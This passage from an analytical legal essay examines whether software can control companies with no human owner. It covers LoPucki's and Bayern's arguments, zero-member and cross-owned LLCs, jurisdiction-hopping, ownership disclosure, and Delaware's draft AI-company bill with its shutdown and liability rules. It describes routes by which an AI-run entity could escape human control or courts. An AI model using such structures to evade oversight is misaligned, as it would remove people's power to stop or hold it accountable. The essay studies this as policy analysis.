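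LoPucki gives an example in which ten jurisdictions are each considering a ban on algorithmic entities, and each has a 90% chance of adopting it. He writes that an entity with a copy in all ten would "expect to survive in one". This is correct as an average, since 10 × 0.1 = 1, but all ten jurisdictions could still adopt the ban. If their decisions are independent, the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one copy survives. For a 90% chance of survival, the entity would need copies in 22 such jurisdictions.

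Legislatures seldom decide independently. Suppose all ten react to the same scandal and always make the same decision. The average is still one surviving copy, but the chance that any survives falls to 10%, because nine times out of ten all the copies are banned. If instead each new ban makes the remaining jurisdictions more eager to sell charters to entities that need a new jurisdiction, the chance could be well above 65%. The chance of survival therefore depends on how governments compete for charters.

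### Bayern's answers in 2019 and 2021

Bayern did not respond to these arguments in his 2019 essay, which left the benefits and dangers of autonomous entities for "another time". He did describe one reaction to his technique as "honest horror", and he quoted LoPucki in saying that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. Only the quoted words are LoPucki's, and Bayern supplied the rest of the sentence.

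LoPucki's sentence is about recognizing the range of matters that company law governs. He complains in his introduction that scholars treat this law as a private matter among a company's officers, directors and shareholders, when it also determines who can control a company and what governments know about it. His argument is compatible with Bayern's legal premises, and his warning depends on one of them, that software can lawfully control a company. He rejects the further claim that this adds little danger.

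The 2021 book's chapter on the advantages of autonomous organizations discusses both dead-hand control and the dangers of AI under the heading "Apparent Problems That Aren't Really Problems". In the preface, Bayern doubts that human-like AI is coming soon. Software has improved so much since then that this doubt is less reassuring now, but his legal argument doesn't rely on it.

Bayern also answers the objection that dealing with software offends human dignity. He thinks working for an AI is probably no less dignified than working for a modern corporation. This seems a fair reply to people who find the idea distasteful, but it doesn't address LoPucki's worry about harm.

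More usefully, the book argues that private law should pay much less attention to what legal actors intend. This would close part of the accountability gap, because victims could recover money without proving anyone's intention. Criminal punishment is harder to fix this way, because a company without humans has nobody to imprison. For companies with outdated rules, the book considers having courts administer or dissolve them, or correct their founding documents. In a zero-member LLC, the state or other outsiders would have to ask the court to act.

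Bayern says in the preface that he is no techno-utopian and that the social effects of technology have been extremely hard to predict. He treats this unpredictability as a reason to be modest about predicting the dangers, but it applies equally to the benefits. Such uncertainty supports an experiment only if people can stop it when it goes wrong.

### Software managers and human owners

Bayern and LoPucki both discuss companies in which software makes the decisions and no human can overrule it. Other scholars have considered these two features separately.

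Carla Reyes, in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021), reports that several states have changed their business law to accommodate autonomous businesses, so some of the experimenting that Bayern wanted has begun. In her summary of the article, *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), she warns that lawmakers who don't investigate the technology and its social setting will perpetuate myths and may make the risks worse. Her warning counts against a premise that Bayern and LoPucki share, that these companies can be judged as a class. Bayern's technique treats a vending script and an advanced AI alike, and LoPucki attributes ruthlessness to algorithmic entities in general, although a script that reorders soda has little scope for ruthlessness whether or not it has an owner.

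In an essay republished by SmartCompany, scholars of AI and law accept Bayern's reading of the statutes. They say that zero-member LLCs are possible in some states and make possible companies operated by AIs. They propose teaching AIs to obey the law. This remedy treats the software's goals as the source of danger, and LoPucki's claim about ruthlessness also concerns those goals. Such teaching could protect the public from a careless founder, but it would do much less about a founder who wants the software to break the law and can choose which software to use.

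In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reject the idea that AI systems are candidates for legal personhood. They treat the systems as agents without personhood and attribute their conduct to identifiable humans through existing rules, such as the one that makes employers liable for what their employees do. They argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind to find intent, because the law routinely infers or imputes it. If they are right, the accountability gap is narrower than LoPucki believes. But their approach needs a human to whom a court can attribute the conduct, and Bayern's fourth step removes the last human from the company. A court would have to go back to the founder, who may have died or hidden behind another company.

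Rhee, whose article on AI and corporate boards disagrees with LoPucki about Delaware law, would allow AI managers only in private companies and firms that are not corporations. Rhee thus accepts Bayern's premise that software can usefully run a business, but not his preference for broad experimentation. Rhee's limit doesn't by itself keep a human in control, because it would still allow AI managers in LLCs, the kind of firm at the center of Bayern's technique.

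In March 2026 the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. Like Bayern and LoPucki, they accept that software can benefit from a company's legal identity, but they reject companies without owners. Owners have money to lose, so a fine on the company gives them a reason to care how it behaves. But owners restore the human check that LoPucki wants only if they can also replace the software. Without that power, an A-corp would still be an algorithmic entity under his definition, even though humans would collect the profits.

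## Whether legislatures could stop it

Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend" the LLC acts, and the amendments would be easy to draft. One sentence making RULLCA's ninety-day limit mandatory would defeat his fourth step. Another could require a human somewhere in every LLC's chain of ownership, which would also rule out the cross-owned pair. LoPucki replies that an amendment by one legislature would achieve little. Because governments compete for charters and companies can easily move, LoPucki thinks it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities".

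### How a company escapes a rule

Founders could avoid one state's restrictions because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which a company's internal governance follows the law of the place where it was formed. Suppose Illinois requires every LLC to have a human in control. A founder in Chicago can form the vending company in a state with no such rule and still put the machines in Illinois. Illinois can tax the sales, inspect the machines and hear injured customers' claims. But who may own and run the company is an internal matter, so an Illinois court would normally apply the other state's law.

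If the other state then copies Illinois, the company can move again. Many statutes let a company convert into one governed by another state's law while remaining the same legal person, so it keeps its property and contracts. The software could also form a new company elsewhere and transfer everything to it. LoPucki analyzes the mobility of algorithms, of assets and operations, and of entities separately. The vending company, for example, could move its program and charter quickly but would have to leave its machines where Illinois can seize them. An online business would leave much less property behind.

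Governments know that companies can leave, and some depend on the revenue those companies bring in. According to Spotlight Delaware, more than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. LoPucki argues that competition among governments for companies serves to deregulate them and to protect the deregulation from voters. He predicts a race to "no meaningful regulation at all".

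Most scholars of company law view the competition more favorably. Roberta Romano of Yale called it the "genius of American corporate law" in 1993, because it makes states sensitive to what investors want. A company that needs lenders and shareholders has reason to accept rules that reassure them. But a company that raises no outside money and intends to break the law needs only one lax jurisdiction, even if Romano is right about ordinary businesses.

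A weaker point in LoPucki's mechanism is its reliance on the internal affairs doctrine, which legislatures can change. Illinois could require any company to name a human with the power to stop its software before doing business there. Congress could impose the same requirement nationwide. Either law would apply to companies wherever they were formed, but officials would have to find out which companies software controls.

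### Who is behind the company

LoPucki reports that most American states sell anonymous entities. *Global Shell Games*, a study based on 7,462 requests to company-formation agents around the world, found that nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. An agent who doesn't check a customer's identity won't notice if the customer is software.

LoPucki traces the danger to four features of company law. Removing it would mean changing all of them:

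- Software can lawfully control LLCs and most other kinds of entity in most countries, so each of those forms would need a rule requiring human control.
- Companies can change their governing law quickly, so the rule would have to follow a company when it moves.
- Governments can't tell who controls the companies they charter, so they would have to collect and check that information.
- Governments compete for charters, so they would need a common rule that none of them could undercut.

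LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill to make companies disclose their owners had a 1% chance of becoming law. On January 1, 2021, Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act by overriding President Trump's veto of the defense bill that contained it. The act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the humans who actually own or control them, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

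About three years after LoPucki's article appeared, Congress overrode the states on the kind of secrecy they had been selling, which counts against his argument. The 1% figure was also weak evidence from the start, because it concerned one bill, and proposals of this kind often fail several times before they pass.

In March 2025, however, FinCEN issued an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from the duty to report. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state still had to do so. A software-run company could now avoid federal disclosure by forming in the United States, whereas LoPucki's argument suggests it would go abroad. The exemption supports LoPucki's conclusion that governments would not learn who controls companies. It does not support his explanation, which is competition for charters, because a federal agency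 granted the exemption without any state having to win such a competition. A later administration could withdraw it without a new law from Congress.

Even in full force, the act would have been a poor fit for algorithmic entities. It defines a beneficial owner as an individual, and FinCEN expected every company to have at least one to report. A zero-member LLC that reported truthfully might have had nobody to name. That would have drawn attention to it, but a founder could have avoided this by listing a nominee.

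### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 legislated about AI more directly, denying it legal personhood along with such things as animals and rivers. These laws don't obviously apply to Bayern's scheme, because the only legal person in it is an ordinary LLC.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in a similar role. Bayern's member-managed LLC appoints no manager, and its operating agreement merely treats a program's outputs as the company's decisions. The ban would therefore apply only if an Ohio court decided that supplying those outputs is a "similar role". Even then, founders could form their companies in another state.

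Wyoming's 2021 law on decentralized autonomous organizations, which people govern through software on a blockchain, let an LLC declare itself algorithmically managed on the condition that its software could be modified. This prevents a founder from locking the program forever, but it keeps a human in control only if a human has the power to make the changes.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

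Delaware now proposes to change its company law to specifically allow AI agents to be managers. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that this sets the proposal apart from the laws of several states that recognize businesses governed through blockchain software.

The project began in 2025 with a joint resolution, a first step toward a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which regulators can waive some rules. The trial itself would need legislation, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), and the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to work on a draft. Around the same time, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, GovTech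 reported. Bayern's technique avoids this problem because a human founder files the papers.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of June 2, 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the business without routine human supervision and would have to document every action in a signed record. The company would have one member, who would have to supply the starting capital and add more whenever the company fell short. The trial would last 30 months, and each test could last at most 24 months.

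The draft settles the question that divided Bayern and Scherer by requiring an AIC to dissolve when it has no member, whatever its operating agreement says. The member can retrain the AI agent or alter its abilities. If the company loses its agent, the member has 30 days to designate a new one and must run the business until the new agent is in place.

The draft also addresses concealment. A company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for, and its public certificate must state that an AI agent manages it. Before dealing with anyone, the company must disclose who its member is, that the state does not endorse the company, when the test will end and where to complain. The draft defines a "counterparty" as an entity and excludes individuals. Read literally, this lets an AIC test its business only with other organizations, so Bayern's vending machines could not sell a soda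 to a passer-by.

Another provision would address the accountability gap by creating a presumption that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. A victim who had to show intent could start from that presumption, without having to examine the program.

These provisions make it much harder to run a company with no human in control, but they don't quite require a human. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) described the member as "a person or an entity". The draft's general rules allow a human member, but only an organization formed in Delaware can apply for the trial, and the successful applicant must become the member. Every AIC in the trial would therefore belong to another organization. One AIC cannot own another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC can own one,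 and the draft doesn't require a human to own that LLC. In principle, an AIC's owner could be one of two LLCs that own each other.

Getting such an arrangement past the officials would be difficult. An applicant must name a human contact, disclose the legal history of its key personnel and swear that it can shut the agent down. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice decides whether to admit the applicant, and the Secretary of State can later order the company dissolved. But the shutdown requirement is in the rules for the trial, not the general rules for AICs. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" if the trial goes well. Unless legislators carried that requirement over, a permanent AIC law would lack the draft's clearest guarantee that somebody can stop the software.

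### The liability shield

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial for its liability shield. Membership alone would not make a member liable for the AIC's debts. As long as the AIC was adequately capitalized, a court also could not hold the member responsible just because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent.

The shield has exceptions for fraud, for willful violations of law, and for business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Under the draft, a violation is willful even if the person did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited conduct of that kind.

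Critics disagree about whether the shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection at all.

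The draft gives grounds for both complaints. An AIC is adequately capitalized only if its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and the company has $150,000 when a court orders it to pay $1 million in damages. It now needs more than $1.1 million in assets, so the member must put in more than $950,000. The draft lets creditors enforce that duty. On this reading, the member pays nearly the whole judgment, which limited liability is meant to prevent.

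Yet the draft also provides that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being a member. A court would have to reconcile this with the duty to contribute. If the duty prevails, victims are well protected and few companies will want to join. If the protection from liability prevails, Baker's objection is much stronger, because a member could put in the minimum, collect the profits and leave victims to claim against whatever the company has left.

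### Whether Delaware supports LoPucki

Much of the story fits LoPucki's account of competition. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission in June that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Norm Ai, which John Nay runs, leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to take part.

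Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also share LoPucki's premise that companies will go wherever the law suits them. Nay and Gervais argued in 2023 that, in several states, no law clearly stops an AI from running a company alone. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez now argue that unless autonomous businesses have an accountable legal home in the United States, they will move abroad and onto "anonymous infrastructure" that no court can reach. They treat this mobility, which LoPucki considers a danger, as a reason for Delaware to offer its own legal form for such businesses.

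Their argument works best for businesses that want to obey the law and have a recognized way to use AI agents. It does little to address the founders who worried LoPucki, because someone who plans to hide from courts will not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

Delaware's draft contains more conditions than LoPucki's theory predicts. If states were racing to no meaningful regulation, the draft should have been closer to an ordinary LLC with an AI manager. Instead, Delaware's officials propose compulsory capital, records and disclosure, and a power to close the company. They can ask for these conditions because they offer a liability shield in return. The draft is therefore evidence that a state can attach conditions to a benefit that companies want.

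The draft adds new chapters to Delaware's code but doesn't change the existing LLC statute, so anyone who wants to try Bayern's technique can still form an ordinary LLC and skip the capital requirement and the committee. The draft therefore doesn't show that a state can impose those conditions on companies that don't want the shield it offers. A harder test would come if Delaware applied the same conditions to every company that software controls, or if another state offered the shield without them.

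Congress may act before any state faces that test. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer requesting documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, and Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. In its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also complained of a lack of transparency. The draft does keep much from the public. State officials could inspect an AIC's records, but Quinn points out that many of the records companies submit to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

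A federal statute would prevent escape from one American state to another, but not escape abroad. So far Comer has opened an investigation but has not proposed a bill. Delaware's bill was still a draft on November 19, 2026, and Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, does not expect the legislature to consider it until 2027. The bill imposes a tax, so it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.
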